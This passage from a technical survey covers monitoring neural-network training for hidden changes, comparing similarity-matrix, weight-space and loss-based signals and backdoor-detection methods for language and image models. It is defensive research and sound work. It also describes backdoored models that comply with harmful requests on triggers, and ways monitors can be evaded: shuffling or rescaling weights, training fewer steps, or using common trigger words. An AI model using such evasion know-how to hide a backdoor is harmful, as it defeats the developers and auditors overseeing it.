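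These peaks can be brief. In singular learning theory, the probability of a phase is roughly exp(−F), where

F = nL + λ log n

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the lowest loss in the phase, and λ is the phase's local learning coefficient, which is larger for more complex solutions. Suppose V has a loss 0.01 lower than U but a λ 10 higher. The two phases are equally likely when 0.01n = 10 log n, at n ≈ 9,100. V's share of the probability rises from 5% to 95% between about 8,800 and 9,450 examples, so a monitor with widely spaced checkpoints could easily miss the peak.

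This calculation describes an ideal Bayesian learner. Lee and colleagues say the main theoretical gap is between Bayesian learning and the gradient descent that developers use. A sampler that stays very close to the checkpoint may also never reach the other phase, in which case the extra term wouldn't appear.

### Dogs, sparrows and pines

Lee and colleagues tested their predictions on a two-layer linear network that learned the features of eight living things, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine. The features form a hierarchy of animals and plants, then groups such as mammals and birds, and then individual species. Earlier theory by Andrew Saxe and colleagues gives the time at which such a network has half learned a distinction:

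t = (τ/2s) log(s/g₀ − 1)

where s is the strength of the distinction in the data, g₀ is its tiny initial strength in the network, and τ sets the time scale. Broad distinctions involve more of the examples, so they are stronger and the network learns them first.

The dog's influence followed the same order. While the network was learning to tell animals from plants, extra weight on the dog helped with the sparrow and hurt with the pine. Later, when the network was learning to separate mammals from birds, extra weight on the dog hurt with the sparrow. The dog's effects on the cat and the penguin were similar at first but later diverged. Influence peaked when the network's hidden activations for the corresponding groups separated.

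To check these results, the researchers retrained the network without the dog and compared the losses on the other examples throughout training. The pattern was similar to that of the estimated influence. This agreement is slightly weaker evidence because they had chosen the sampler settings that best matched retraining. But a formula derived for this network, which involves no sampling, also gave a similar pattern.

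Another experiment removed the dog for only 100 passes through the data, starting at different times. Removing it around pass 3,000 hurt learning of the cat the most, and removing it around pass 6,000 helped the most. For the sparrow, the critical time came earlier. These times matched the estimated influence, so the changes in its sign were real effects of the data.

This is a problem for methods such as TracIn that add up influence over checkpoints. An example that helps early and hurts later could have a total near 0, even though it mattered at both times.

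### Repeated text in Pythia

Lee and colleagues then studied Pythia-14M and sorted tokens into classes such as word endings, opening brackets and closing brackets. Another class was induction tokens, which complete a pattern from earlier in the text, such as the second "cat" in "the cat … the cat". At each checkpoint they calculated the average correlation between the losses for every pair of classes, leaving out pairs of identical tokens.

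The correlation among induction tokens began to strengthen as early as step 128, grew until about step 30,000 and then declined. Tigges and colleagues had found a similar pattern in the circuit that Pythia models use for induction. Opening and closing brackets helped each other very early in training but soon began to interfere. When brackets were separated by type, however, square, curly and angle brackets each came to help their own partners, while round ones didn't. An average over a whole class can therefore hide opposite changes within it.

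The public checkpoints were too far apart to show exactly when induction appeared, so the researchers trained their own Pythia-14M and saved it every 100 steps. They probed it with sequences of random tokens in which the second half repeated the first. The correlation between the repeated halves of different sequences rose suddenly, while correlations involving the unrepeated halves stayed low, a clear sign of a new ability. But the induction score, which directly measures how strongly an attention head copies from earlier repetitions, had begun to rise just before that. The matrix therefore would not have alerted anyone sooner if they already knew to look for induction.

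In a further test on a model with 3 million weights, Lee and colleagues multiplied the loss on induction tokens by four during different 500-step windows. In the earliest windows, this delayed induction or prevented it from forming properly. Starting at step 2,000 made little difference, and starting at step 4,000 or 5,000 sped up induction. In an unmodified run, the correlations strengthened fastest in those later windows. All the runs used the same starting weights and data order, so it is unclear how much the timing would vary with another seed.

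### One development, four seeds

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, followed another small language model, with 3 million weights and 16 attention heads. They computed each token's susceptibility to every head and mapped the tokens with UMAP, so their results describe how tokens relate to one another.

The maps cover 260,000 tokens at four checkpoints. At step 900, tokens of different kinds were mostly mixed together. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, as the induction circuit formed, induction tokens moved away from the rest. The second principal component's share of the variance among those tokens rose from 2.3% to 6.4%.

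The maps also showed a previously unnoticed structure, which Wang and colleagues call the spacing fin. It consists of spaces and line breaks that follow other spaces, arranged roughly by how many spaces come before them, which suggests that the model had learned to count spaces. These tokens formed a separate cluster at step 9,000 and had rejoined the main body of the map by step 17,500.

Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis on three more models with different seeds. The heads responsible for induction differed from model to model, but the maps looked much alike, with the same kinds of tokens in similar places and a spacing fin in each. The researchers judged this similarity by eye, but it suggests that developers can compare relations between examples across runs even when the corresponding parts of the models do different jobs.

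Differences between seeds could also easily cause a false alarm. All four models were healthy, but the spacing tokens separated from the main body in two of them. An alarm for detached clusters would have gone off for those two if it had been set using only the other two.

### Four stickered pictures out of twenty

A small invented example shows how different statistics respond to a change in a few examples. Take a probe set of ten cows and ten camels, with stickers on two of the cows and two of the camels. At the first checkpoint, the loss correlation is 0.1 between two pictures of the same animal and 0 between a cow and a camel. By the second checkpoint, the model has become better at telling the animals apart and has also started to respond to the stickers. The correlations have changed as follows:

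| | Plain cow | Stickered cow | Plain camel | Stickered camel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cow | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Stickered cow | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | +0.5 |
| Plain camel | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Stickered camel | −0.1 | +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 |

Each picture's correlation with itself stays at 1. In a healthy run, the stickers would have no effect, and every entry would change by +0.1 or −0.1 depending on the animals. This is how the statistics compare:

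| Statistic | Healthy run | Run with stickers |
|---|---|---|
| CKA between the two checkpoints | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Average change between cows and camels | −0.10 | −0.08 |
| Largest typical change in any row | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Largest eigenvalue of the change | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Second-largest eigenvalue | −0.1 | 1.5 |
| Largest average change within any group of four | 0.1 | 0.5 |

CKA barely changes, as with the ten examples in a thousand, and Griffiths and Musolesi saw it fall much further during harmless fine-tuning. Averages over blocks of the matrix reveal the change only if someone has chosen the right blocks. The change would be obvious with the pictures grouped by sticker, but grouping them by animal nearly hides it.

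The row score is the root mean square of the changes in one row, excluding the diagonal. It is more than twice as high for the stickered pictures as for the plain ones, and it takes almost no computation. But it doesn't distinguish four pictures that have become linked to each other from four that have changed for unrelated reasons.

An eigenvector of the change matrix gives each picture a weight, and pictures with large weights of the same sign have become more alike. The leading eigenvector separates cows from camels, which is the healthy change, and gives the stickered pictures smaller weights than the plain ones. The second eigenvector has equal weights on the four stickered pictures and 0 on all the others. In general, if m examples become more similar to one another by s, they contribute an eigenvalue of about s(m − 1). A healthy change of size a that divides n examples into two halves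 contributes about a(n − 1), which can easily be the largest eigenvalue. In a real case of this kind, the spacing fin was invisible in a plot of the first three principal components of the susceptibilities. Wang and colleagues suspect that the information was in the fourth or later components, each of which accounted for at most 0.33% of the variance.

Searching for a small, tightly linked group gives the clearest result. A computer can check all 4,845 ways to choose four pictures from twenty. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten examples from a thousand, so a larger monitor would need a shortcut, such as starting with the pair whose similarity has risen most and adding one example at a time. Checking more groups also makes it more likely that one will score high by chance. If each entry had random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best group in the healthy run would average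 a little over 0.2 instead of 0.1. That is still far below 0.5, but a weaker backdoor could be hard to distinguish from groups that score high by chance.

### Testing whether the group is special

A permutation test is useful when someone has picked the suspicious group before looking at the matrix. The average change among the four stickered pictures is 0.5. To see how unusual this is, the monitor calculates the same average for other groups of four pictures and counts how many have an average at least as high.

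The other groups should have the same mix of animals, because changes between cows and camels differ from changes within one species even in a healthy run. There are 45 ways to choose two cows from ten and 45 ways to choose two camels, giving 45 × 45 = 2,025 groups. Only the stickered group reaches 0.5, so the p-value is 1/2,025, or about 0.0005. With real classes, matching the mix also controls for the correlations that Adam and colleagues found between examples with the same label, even in an untrained network.

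The same test doesn't work for a group found by searching for the highest score. Shuffling the names of the pictures doesn't change the highest score in the matrix, so every shuffle would give the same result. A small p-value also shows only that the change is concentrated in the chosen group, not that it is harmful. For example, spaces that follow other spaces would probably pass the test easily, and they are harmless.

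Part of the change may come from the measurement itself. Loss correlations are estimated from a limited number of weight draws. With 800 independent draws, the typical error for a correlation near 0 is 1/√800, or about 0.035. Lee and colleagues used 800 draws per checkpoint for Pythia-14M, but successive draws in a chain resemble one another, so the real error was probably larger. Running the sampler twice on the same checkpoint would show how much of the change is noise.

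### Setting a threshold from clean runs

The most direct way to find out what is normal is to train several clean models with different seeds and calculate the statistic at every checkpoint. For each run, the monitor keeps the highest value. It then raises an alarm if a new run exceeds the highest value from all the clean ones. If the new run is also clean, each of the m + 1 runs is equally likely to have the highest value, so the chance of a false alarm is

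1/(m + 1)

If the monitor raises an alarm only when a run's statistic is higher than in every clean run, the false alarm rate is 5% with 19 clean runs and 1% with 99. This holds for any statistic, including the score of the best group found by a search, as long as the monitor performs the same search on every run.

Using one maximum per run matters because monitors check many checkpoints. With a 1% false alarm rate at each checkpoint and 100 independent checkpoints, 63% of clean runs would set off at least one alarm. Checkpoints from the same run resemble one another, so the actual rate would be lower, but still well above 1%.

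The rapid changes at the start would dominate a single threshold for the whole run. It is better to subtract the clean runs' average at each stage and divide by their standard deviation, which gives a standardised score z. But stages don't always begin at the same step. Wang and colleagues note small differences in timing between their four seeds, and an ordinary transition that arrives a few hundred steps early could look alarming. Matching checkpoints by training loss instead of step number might help, but a transition can happen with little change in the loss.

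Repeating a run with different seeds captures only the variation from the initial weights and the order of the data. If the new run uses a different dataset, the matrix may change for reasons that were absent from the clean runs. The best comparison for a fine-tune on legal documents would be clean fine-tunes on other legal documents, but a developer may not have such runs.

### Lasting changes and brief ones

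Change-point detection looks at how a statistic develops over several checkpoints. One standard method, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, keeps a running total:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − 0.5)

and raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit, such as 4. If z rises to 1.5 and stays there, S grows by 1 at each checkpoint, and the alarm comes at the fifth. No single score of 1.5 would have been remarkable. If z jumps to 3 once and then returns to 0, S reaches 2.5 and is back to 0 five checkpoints later, without an alarm.

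This makes CUSUM good at detecting a group that forms slowly, but it can miss the brief peaks that Lee and colleagues predict at transitions. A monitor can run both kinds of check as long as it sets their limits together on the same clean runs, because two alarms that each have a 1% false alarm rate can together raise false alarms in up to 2% of healthy runs.

The two checks call for different responses. After a brief peak, a developer can save more checkpoints around that step and read the examples whose similarities changed most, which takes little time and doesn't interrupt training. A lasting change in a group that stayed stable in every clean run is a better reason than a brief peak to pause training and test the model's behaviour.

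## Signals from the weights and from the loss

Similarity matrices need a probe set, clean runs for comparison and, for the loss kernel, hours of GPU time. Weight-space and loss-based signals usually need much less, and some use numbers the training program already computes. The best recent weight-space methods also made very few errors in the tests reported in their own papers.

### Size, gradient and rotation

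Let ΔW be a checkpoint's weights minus the weights at the start of training. The update norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of ΔW. Computing it takes one pass over the weights and no data, but requires the starting model.

The gradient norm is the same calculation applied to the current gradient. Many developers already compute it to limit the size of each training step. It jumps when a batch conflicts with what the model has learned, and it shrinks as the model comes to fit its data.

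Neither norm depends on direction, so fine-tuning on recipes and fine-tuning on harmful instructions can give the same value. LoRA makes direction fairly easy to follow, because it writes the update as a product of two small matrices:

ΔW = (α/r)BA

where B has r columns, A has r rows and α is a fixed constant. With r = 1, B is a single vector, and a monitor can measure how far it rotates between checkpoints. A sudden turn means that training has started to change something else, and researchers have studied such turns as a sign of emergent misalignment. With a larger r, replacing B with BR and A with R⁻¹A leaves the product unchanged for any invertible matrix R. A monitor should then compare the products, because B can rotate without any change to the model.

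### How much room the weights have

The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how tightly the data constrain the weights near a checkpoint. The nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the checkpoint's form a region whose volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε shrinks. If the loss rises as ½hw² in one weight w, the region has width 2√(2ε/h), so λ = ½. Each further direction of this kind adds ½, and a direction that doesn't affect the loss adds 0.

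In the three-weight network f(x) = a(w·x), the output depends only on the products aw₁ and aw₂. If the data determine both products, they constrain two directions in weight space and leave one free, so λ is 1 instead of 1.5.

The usual estimate comes from the same random draws of the weights as the loss kernel:

estimated λ = nβ × (average loss over the draws − loss at the checkpoint)

In the one-weight example without localisation, the draws have variance 1/(nβh), so the average rise in loss is 1/(2nβ) and the formula gives the correct value, ½. The estimate needs only the average training loss at each draw, and no probe set. A jump in the estimate suggests that the model has changed how it solves its task, but a single number for the whole model can't identify the examples involved. The sampling problems that Ji and colleagues found in a model with a billion weights also apply here.

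### Losses, one example at a time

The average training loss requires no extra computation, but it can hide changes in a few examples. Tracking each example's loss separately makes these changes visible. If the model learns ten poisoned examples before the rest, their ten loss curves drop early, however large the training set is. Anti-Backdoor Learning relies on this early drop, and other methods use individual losses to find examples that a model gets wrong when it uses a shortcut.

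Loss variance measures how much an example's loss changes, either between checkpoints or when the weights are changed at random. Adam and colleagues used the variance under random weight changes to detect mislabelled images, with an AUROC of 95.8%. A monitor can get a relational signal by instead correlating one example's loss curve with another's.

| Signal | What it needs | Extra work per checkpoint |
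|---|---|---|
| Update norm | Starting weights | One pass over the weights |
| Singular vectors of the update | Starting weights | One decomposition per weight matrix |
| LoRA rotation | The previous checkpoint | Almost none |
| Gradient norm | The current training batch | Almost none |
| Local learning coefficient | A sample of training data | Hundreds or thousands of sampling steps |
| Training loss | The current training batch | None |
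| Loss curves of single examples | Examples with correct answers | One forward pass per example |
| Loss variance under random movements | Examples with correct answers | One forward pass per example per draw |

### What a trigger leaves in the weights

The singular value decomposition splits an update into simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The vectors all have length 1, and the singular values σ are ordered from largest to smallest. For an input activation a, the update changes the layer's output by σ₁(v₁·a)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·a)u₂ + … . Each v is therefore an input pattern that now produces a different output, and the matching u is the direction of that change.

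Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the leading u vectors to monitor fine-tuned language models. They give a simple case in which the approach has to work. Suppose that a trigger always produces the same activation v at the input of a layer. The gradient for that layer's weights is then gvᵀ, where g is the gradient with respect to the layer's output. After T training steps on the trigger,

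ΔW = −η(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T)vᵀ

This weight change has only one singular direction, so someone who has never seen the trigger can still recover its activation pattern from the weights. Real fine-tuning mixes many examples, so recovering the pattern this way requires the backdoor to change the weights enough to appear among the leading singular directions.

Reading the weights can help when nobody knows what the hidden training data looked like, because analysing activations can require many examples that resemble it. Zhong and Raghunathan illustrate this on a model with a backdoor, using 313 harmful prompts and 313 harmless ones. When they added copies of all 313 harmful prompts with the trigger, the first two principal components of the activations separated the triggered prompts from the rest. With only ten triggered prompts, those components didn't separate them, but a direction taken from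 the weights of one layer did so cleanly.

The failure also matters for similarity matrices, because the principal components can be computed from the centred Gram matrix. But it isn't decisive, because the spacing fin and the stickered pictures were both clearer in later components than in the first.

### Watch the Weights in use

The monitor takes 20 directions from each of two matrices in every layer except the last three. The attention block writes to the model's activations through one matrix, and the feed-forward block writes through the other. This makes 1,160 directions for Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers.

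Zhong and Raghunathan collect about 50,000 ordinary chats and use nine-tenths of them for calibration. For each direction, they record the lowest and highest cosine similarity with any token's activation in the calibration chats. A later input sets off an alarm if any of its similarities falls outside the range for that direction by more than 0.01. The directions come from the weights, but the alarm depends on a single input's activations, and the method never compares pairs of examples.

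A new ordinary chat has a 1/n chance of being the highest of n chats on any given direction, and the same chance of being the lowest. With t directions, the false alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n, or 5% for 1,160 directions and 45,000 chats. The monitor uses separate ranges for the user's and the assistant's text, which raises the limit to about 10%. The actual rates were much lower, probably because of the 0.01 margin and because a strange chat tends to be strange in many directions.

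They tested the monitor on versions of Llama 2 7B that obey harmful requests when a trigger is present. The last column gives false alarms on ordinary chats:

| Fine-tuning | Trigger | Flagged from the prompt | Flagged by the end of the answer | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One word | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | Several words together | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | Any one of several words | 27.3% | 66.7% | 0.24% |
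| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | "Discussing OpenAI" | 97.0% | 100% | 0.20% |
| All weights | One word | 100% | 100% | 0.56% |
| All weights | Two words together | 100% | 100% | 0.59% |
| All weights | Either of two words | 93.1% | 93.3% | 0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning | One phrase | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

Without any examples of the attack, the method flagged at least 98.7% of triggered prompts on each of the five reinforcement-learning models. BEAT, a defence that uses only the model's answers, flagged between 0.3% and 32% at a false alarm rate of 2%. Flagging prompts by the size of the activation change from the original model worked well on two of the five models but caught only 11.5% of triggered prompts on the worst.

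Common trigger words explain only part of the weak result in the third row. Two of the three words were "2024" and "OpenAI", which appear often in ordinary chats, so calibration had already made them look normal. Retraining with rarer words raised the share flagged from the prompt to 52.5%, but the share flagged by the end of the answer rose only to 69.7%. A trigger that is missed once is also harder to catch later, because the monitor widens its ranges to include each new extreme.

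In the runs that trained all the weights, the monitor already flagged every prompt with a one-word or two-word trigger at step 100, before the backdoors became effective at around step 250. But it could do this only when given a prompt containing a trigger, and a set of harmless probes wouldn't include one.

Detection also depended on how the attacker had trained the model. In an earlier version of the same experiment, poor training data made the backdoored models incoherent, and the monitor flagged between 38% and 82% of triggered prompts on average. The leading directions also don't cover everything in the data. Politics made up 1.7% to 3.7% of samples from the fine-tuning data for OLMo, an open language model, but none of the model's directions had a political label. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that data can be present in the training set without changing the model's behaviour much.

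The monitor also needs the original model. When the fine-tuned weights were decomposed without subtracting the original ones, the monitor still flagged every triggered prompt on two reinforcement-learning models, but only 6% to 41% of them on the other three.

### Comparing an update with known ones

*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, a method for judging a whole checkpoint without running it. TRACE checks whether the checkpoint's update resembles updates from fine-tunes with a known purpose.

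They first fine-tune the same starting model up to 16 times for each of three purposes: complying with harmful requests, refusing them, and doing ordinary useful work. Averaging the harmful updates gives a reference μ_C. The refusing and useful updates, with equal weight, give a non-harmful reference μ_N. For a new checkpoint, TRACE finds the numbers c and d, neither below 0, that bring cμ_C + dμ_N as close as possible to its update. The score is

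s = c / (c + d)

Suppose the references are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). An update of (0.2, 0.8, 0) scores 0.2, and doubling it leaves the score unchanged, because the score doesn't depend on the update's size. An update of (0.2, 0.8, 5) also scores 0.2, even though nearly all of it lies in a direction that neither reference covers.

TRACE computes c and d from a similarity matrix of inner products between updates. Each row of this matrix corresponds to a checkpoint rather than an example, so c and d are weight-space signals.

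Bao and colleagues tested it on Llama, Mistral, Qwen and OLMo models with 7 to 8 billion weights, using LoRA on 100 examples per run. As the harmful share rose from 0 to 100%, the score rose almost in step, with rank correlations of 0.986 to 0.992. The next table gives the AUROC for telling these checkpoints from ones trained only on harmless data. CANARY compares activations before and after fine-tuning, and the other methods read weights:

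| Method | 1% harmful | 2% | 5% | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | 0.718 | 0.843 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Update norm | 0.500 | 0.513 | 0.605 | 0.665 | 0.963 |
| Spectral statistics | 0.553 | 0.583 | 0.570 | 0.540 | 0.828 |
| Watch the Weights, adapted | 0.471 | 0.481 | 0.484 | 0.534 | 0.810 |
| PEFTGuard | 0.481 | 0.509 | 0.435 | 0.439 | 0.316 |
| CANARY | 0.548 | 0.573 | 0.650 | 0.768 | 0.735 |

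At 5%, when only five of the 100 training examples were harmful, the update norm was barely better than guessing. TRACE also passed a stricter test in which both runs used the same harmful prompts in the same order, but one trained the model to comply and the other trained it to refuse. Its AUROC was 0.998 at 5%, so it was detecting what the model learned to do with the prompts, not just their presence.

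The poor score for Watch the Weights is weak evidence about the original method. Bao and colleagues used LoRA to train only the query and value matrices in the attention blocks, which the original method doesn't examine. They therefore applied its decomposition to those matrices and didn't monitor activations.

The sample was also too small to show whether TRACE could reach the false alarm rates that a developer would need for thousands of checkpoints. Each of the four models contributed ten harmful and ten harmless checkpoints at 5%. Pairing each harmful checkpoint with each harmless one from the same model gives 400 pairs in total, so an AUROC of 0.995 corresponds to two pairs in the wrong order.

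In a larger test, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Qwen on 10,000 varied examples, up to 10% of them harmful, and reused the old references. The rank correlations were 0.979 and 0.992. TRACE also worked when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA. Four to eight reference runs for each purpose did nearly as well as 16, so preparing TRACE for a new starting model takes 12 to 24 short runs. After that, scoring a checkpoint requires only computing inner products.

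The score tracks the training data better than it tracks behaviour. Its rank correlation with how often jailbreaking attacks succeeded ranged from 0.716 to 0.931. After controlling for the type of data and the stage of training, the correlations fell to between 0.30 and 0.52 for three models and −0.18 for Mistral. A high score is a good reason to test a checkpoint, but the score wouldn't reliably rank two checkpoints trained on similar data.

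### Why backdoors divide the weight methods

TRACE failed to detect backdoors in models that Bao and colleagues trained to give toxic answers when the prompt contained the word "SolidGoldMagikarp". With the original references, the AUROC was 0.232, so a backdoored checkpoint usually scored lower than a clean one. The score reflects only the part of an update that the references account for, which is the same problem as with the update (0.2, 0.8, 5).

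Adding a backdoor reference raised the AUROC to 0.721, with results ranging from 0.563 on OLMo to 0.990 on Qwen. The reference required 24 runs per model on the same poisoned dataset, so an auditor who could prepare it would already know a great deal about the attack. With eight runs, the AUROC was only about 0.35.

Other researchers have reported perfect detection of backdoors from simpler quantities. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, computed five statistics from the singular values of each of four attention matrices. A simple classifier trained on these 20 numbers correctly classified every unseen LoRA update in three model families. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that norms alone perfectly separated backdoored updates from clean ones in a set made from one Qwen model. The paper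 compared 19 summary statistics, which makes it more likely that one would separate a small set by chance.

In Bao and colleagues' tests, the update norm never exceeded an AUROC of 0.5 on backdoors, and it fell to 0.125 when half the training examples were poisoned, because most of the backdoored updates were then smaller than the clean ones. Bao and colleagues also found that the norm grows with the number of training steps, regardless of what the model learns. If the norm mostly reflects the training recipe, that would explain the conflicting results. A classifier may work very well for a developer who always uses the same recipe, but an attacker can lower the norm by training for fewer steps.

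Singular directions should be harder to disguise in this way, because rescaling an update doesn't rotate them. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) found that the leading direction identified what an image-model adapter had learned to depict. This held under rescaling, added noise and lower numerical precision, and the direction could also reveal subjects hidden behind a trigger.

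### Repeating one step

If the person training the model has to declare each batch, an auditor can check the resulting update directly. *Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) calls this a proof of training steps. The auditor starts from the same checkpoint, repeats one step on the declared batch and measures the distance between the resulting weights and the trainer's. The threshold for that distance is based on the distances between repeated honest runs.

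The auditor updates only the last few layers, which makes the check up to three times faster than the training step. Freezing the earlier layers doesn't matter for one step, because the gradient for the last layers depends on the weights before the step. Over several steps, the frozen layers become out of date relative to the layers being trained, and the comparison becomes less accurate.

Seddik and colleagues tested this on four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. In three of them, comparing only the final layer was enough to detect a batch in which about 10% of the examples were undeclared and poisoned. In the fourth, Llama-3.2-1B, this comparison detected the poisoning only at 50%, although including a few more layers helped. When the trainer hid three poisoned steps, the distance was more than three times as large as after one hidden step.

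The method requires identical hardware and fits poorly with LoRA, which usually leaves the final layer unchanged. It also detects only departures from the declared recipe. If the declared batch contains unnoticed poisoned examples, the auditor will reproduce the poisoned update exactly and approve it.

### Changes that leave the function alone

One argument for relational signals is that they ignore changes in the weights that don't affect what the model does. The rescaling of the three-weight network, which doubles a, halves w and leaves every output unchanged, shows that this is only partly true:

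| Quantity | a = 1, w = (1, 1) | a = 2, w = (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs on (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Update norm, from the first setting | 0 | 1.22 |
| CKA of the hidden value, with the first setting | 1 | 1 |
| Tangent kernel between the two inputs | 1 | 0.25 |
| Correlation of the two losses | 0.04 | 0.0001 |
| Estimated local learning coefficient | 0.63 | 0.81 |

The update norm is large, given that the original weights have a length of only 1.73. The hidden value w·x halves on every input, but CKA stays the same on any probe set where the hidden value varies, because overall scaling does not affect it. The tangent kernel correctly changes, because a training step from the new weights would link the two inputs less strongly. Whether the rescaling matters therefore depends on whether the monitor is meant to describe the present model or predict the next step.

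The loss kernel changes because of how researchers estimate it. Suppose that the network fits both inputs exactly with squared error, and let T be the 2 × 2 table of tangent kernel values. For small movements of the weights, the changes in the two outputs have covariance

T(½nβT + γI)⁻¹

The table uses nβ = 2,000 and γ = 1,000. The correlation between the outputs falls from 0.2 to 0.011, and the correlation between the losses is the square of that between the outputs. The rescaling has an effect only because the localisation term γI measures distance in the original weights. Without this term, T would cancel, but the sampler needs it to stay near the checkpoint. The term also distorts the estimated learning coefficient, whose true value is 1 at both settings.

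CKA passes this test only because the network has a single hidden value. In the four-neuron layer for cows, camels, grass and sand, we can divide the activations of the two animal neurons by 3, multiply those of the two background neurons by 3, and make the opposite changes to their outgoing weights. The model's outputs stay the same, but activations of 0.949 become 0.316 and vice versa. The similarity matrix changes from the first cow and camel table to the second, and CKA falls to 0.22, exactly as it would if the model had begun to sort by background.

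Reordering a model's neurons doesn't affect activation similarities, but it can defeat Watch the Weights. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that an attacker could shuffle the hidden dimensions, making it meaningless to subtract the original weights, though the update norm would be suspiciously large. TRACE has a similar weakness. Bao and colleagues prove that rewriting B and A doesn't affect its score, but in many transformers an attacker could also double the query weights and halve the key weights without changing any output. The update would then contain a full copy of the original query weights, which could swamp the part that TRACE is meant to measure.

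Loss-based signals and similarity matrices avoid all these problems if they are computed only from the model's outputs at the checkpoint. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such exact rewrites, so they matter most when a developer receives a model from someone who may have something to hide.

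## Backdoors

A model trained on pictures of ordinary camels and of stickered cows labelled as camels learns to identify the camels by their shape and to label the cows "camel" because of the sticker. Since all the poisoned pictures depend on this one trigger, the model should link them more tightly to one another than to clean pictures with the same label. This is the main reason to expect relational signals to reveal backdoors.

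Researchers have mostly tested this hypothesis on one finished model and its full training set, including the poisoned examples. That is easier than judging a checkpoint with a few harmless probes.

### Two groups under one label

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) first train a model on the suspect data. For each label, they collect the last hidden layer's activations, compress them to ten numbers per example, and use K-means to split the examples into two groups. K-means keeps the distances between examples in the same group small, so the split depends on how the examples relate to one another.

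K-means returns two groups even when the data are clean, so the defender has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. The most reliable of the three tests that Chen and colleagues tried was to train a new model without one group and see how it labels that group. The new model mostly gives clean examples the label they already had, and poisoned examples the label of the class they came from. A quicker test compares the sizes of the groups. In digit classes with 15% poisoning, the split was 85 to 15, while no clean class split more unevenly than 70 to 30.

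On handwritten digits with 10% poisoning, the method put 99.97% of examples in the right group. Clustering the raw images got only 58.6% right, so the separation came from what the model had learned. The method also made no mistakes on film reviews that ended with the trigger "travelerthehorse". The suspicious group there contained 479 reviews labelled negative, and its most typical words included "good", "fun" and the trigger itself, so anyone who looked would easily see the problem.

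The examples in a varied class could in principle split by subgroup instead of into poisoned and clean. To test this, Chen and colleagues merged 7s, 8s and 9s into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s. Accuracy was still 99.9%. They suspect the model never had to learn to tell 7s, 8s and 9s apart because all three had the same label.

### Scoring examples along one direction

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, score each example instead of splitting the class in two. For each label, they subtract the average activation and find the direction v along which the remaining activations vary most. The score of example i is

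τᵢ = ((hᵢ − h̄) · v)²

where hᵢ is its activation and h̄ is the average. They remove the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the largest number they expect to be poisoned, and retrain.

The direction used in this signal comes from the examples themselves, so the scores can be computed from the similarity matrix alone. If λ is the largest eigenvalue of the centred Gram matrix for that label and u is its eigenvector, then the score of example i is τᵢ = λuᵢ². Examples get high scores when they belong to the largest pattern of similarity within the class.

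The method works if the poisoned group is far enough from the clean one. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class, Δ the distance between the two groups' averages, and σ² the most that either group varies in any direction. Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate the groups, apart from a small share of errors, if

Δ² ≥ 6σ²/ε

A distance Δ of at least 7.7σ is enough for the method to work at 10% poisoning, and at 1% the figure is 24.5σ. The method can also work at smaller distances.

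CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. With 500 poisoned images added to one class, a single round of removal left between 0 and 7 of them. With 250 added, it left between 0 and 57, but retraining still reduced the attack's success to about the level on a clean model.

### Signatures that hide in small components

The poisoned group adds about ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance along the line between the two averages. If the clean images vary much more in some other direction, v will point in that direction instead, and the scores will be of little use for detecting poisoning. CKA is insensitive to small features for the same reason.

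For example, suppose the clean activations have variance 100 along one axis and 1 along another. Poisoned examples make up 5% of the class and lie 6 units away along the second axis. They raise the variance along that axis from 1 to 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 36 = 2.71, which is still far below 100.

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) solves this problem by whitening, which rescales the activations so that the clean examples vary equally in every direction. In the example, the variances become 1 and 2.71, so the poisoned direction now has the larger variance. But nobody knows which examples are clean, and whitening with the variance of the whole class would turn 2.71 into 1 as well and erase the signature. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimator, designed to recover the clean data's average and covariance even when a small share of the examples is poisoned. It then gives each example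 a score that combines several of the directions with the largest variance.

Hayase and colleagues tested this on pictures of trucks with one changed pixel and the label "deer". The table gives the attack's success rate after each defence and retraining:

| Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
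| 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
| 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |

In the last row, the two older defences made things worse because they removed mostly clean images, which left the poisoned ones with a larger share of the class. Part of SPECTRE's advantage comes from the robust estimator. With 125 poisoned images, a version that used the ordinary covariance removed only 51, while the full method removed 124.

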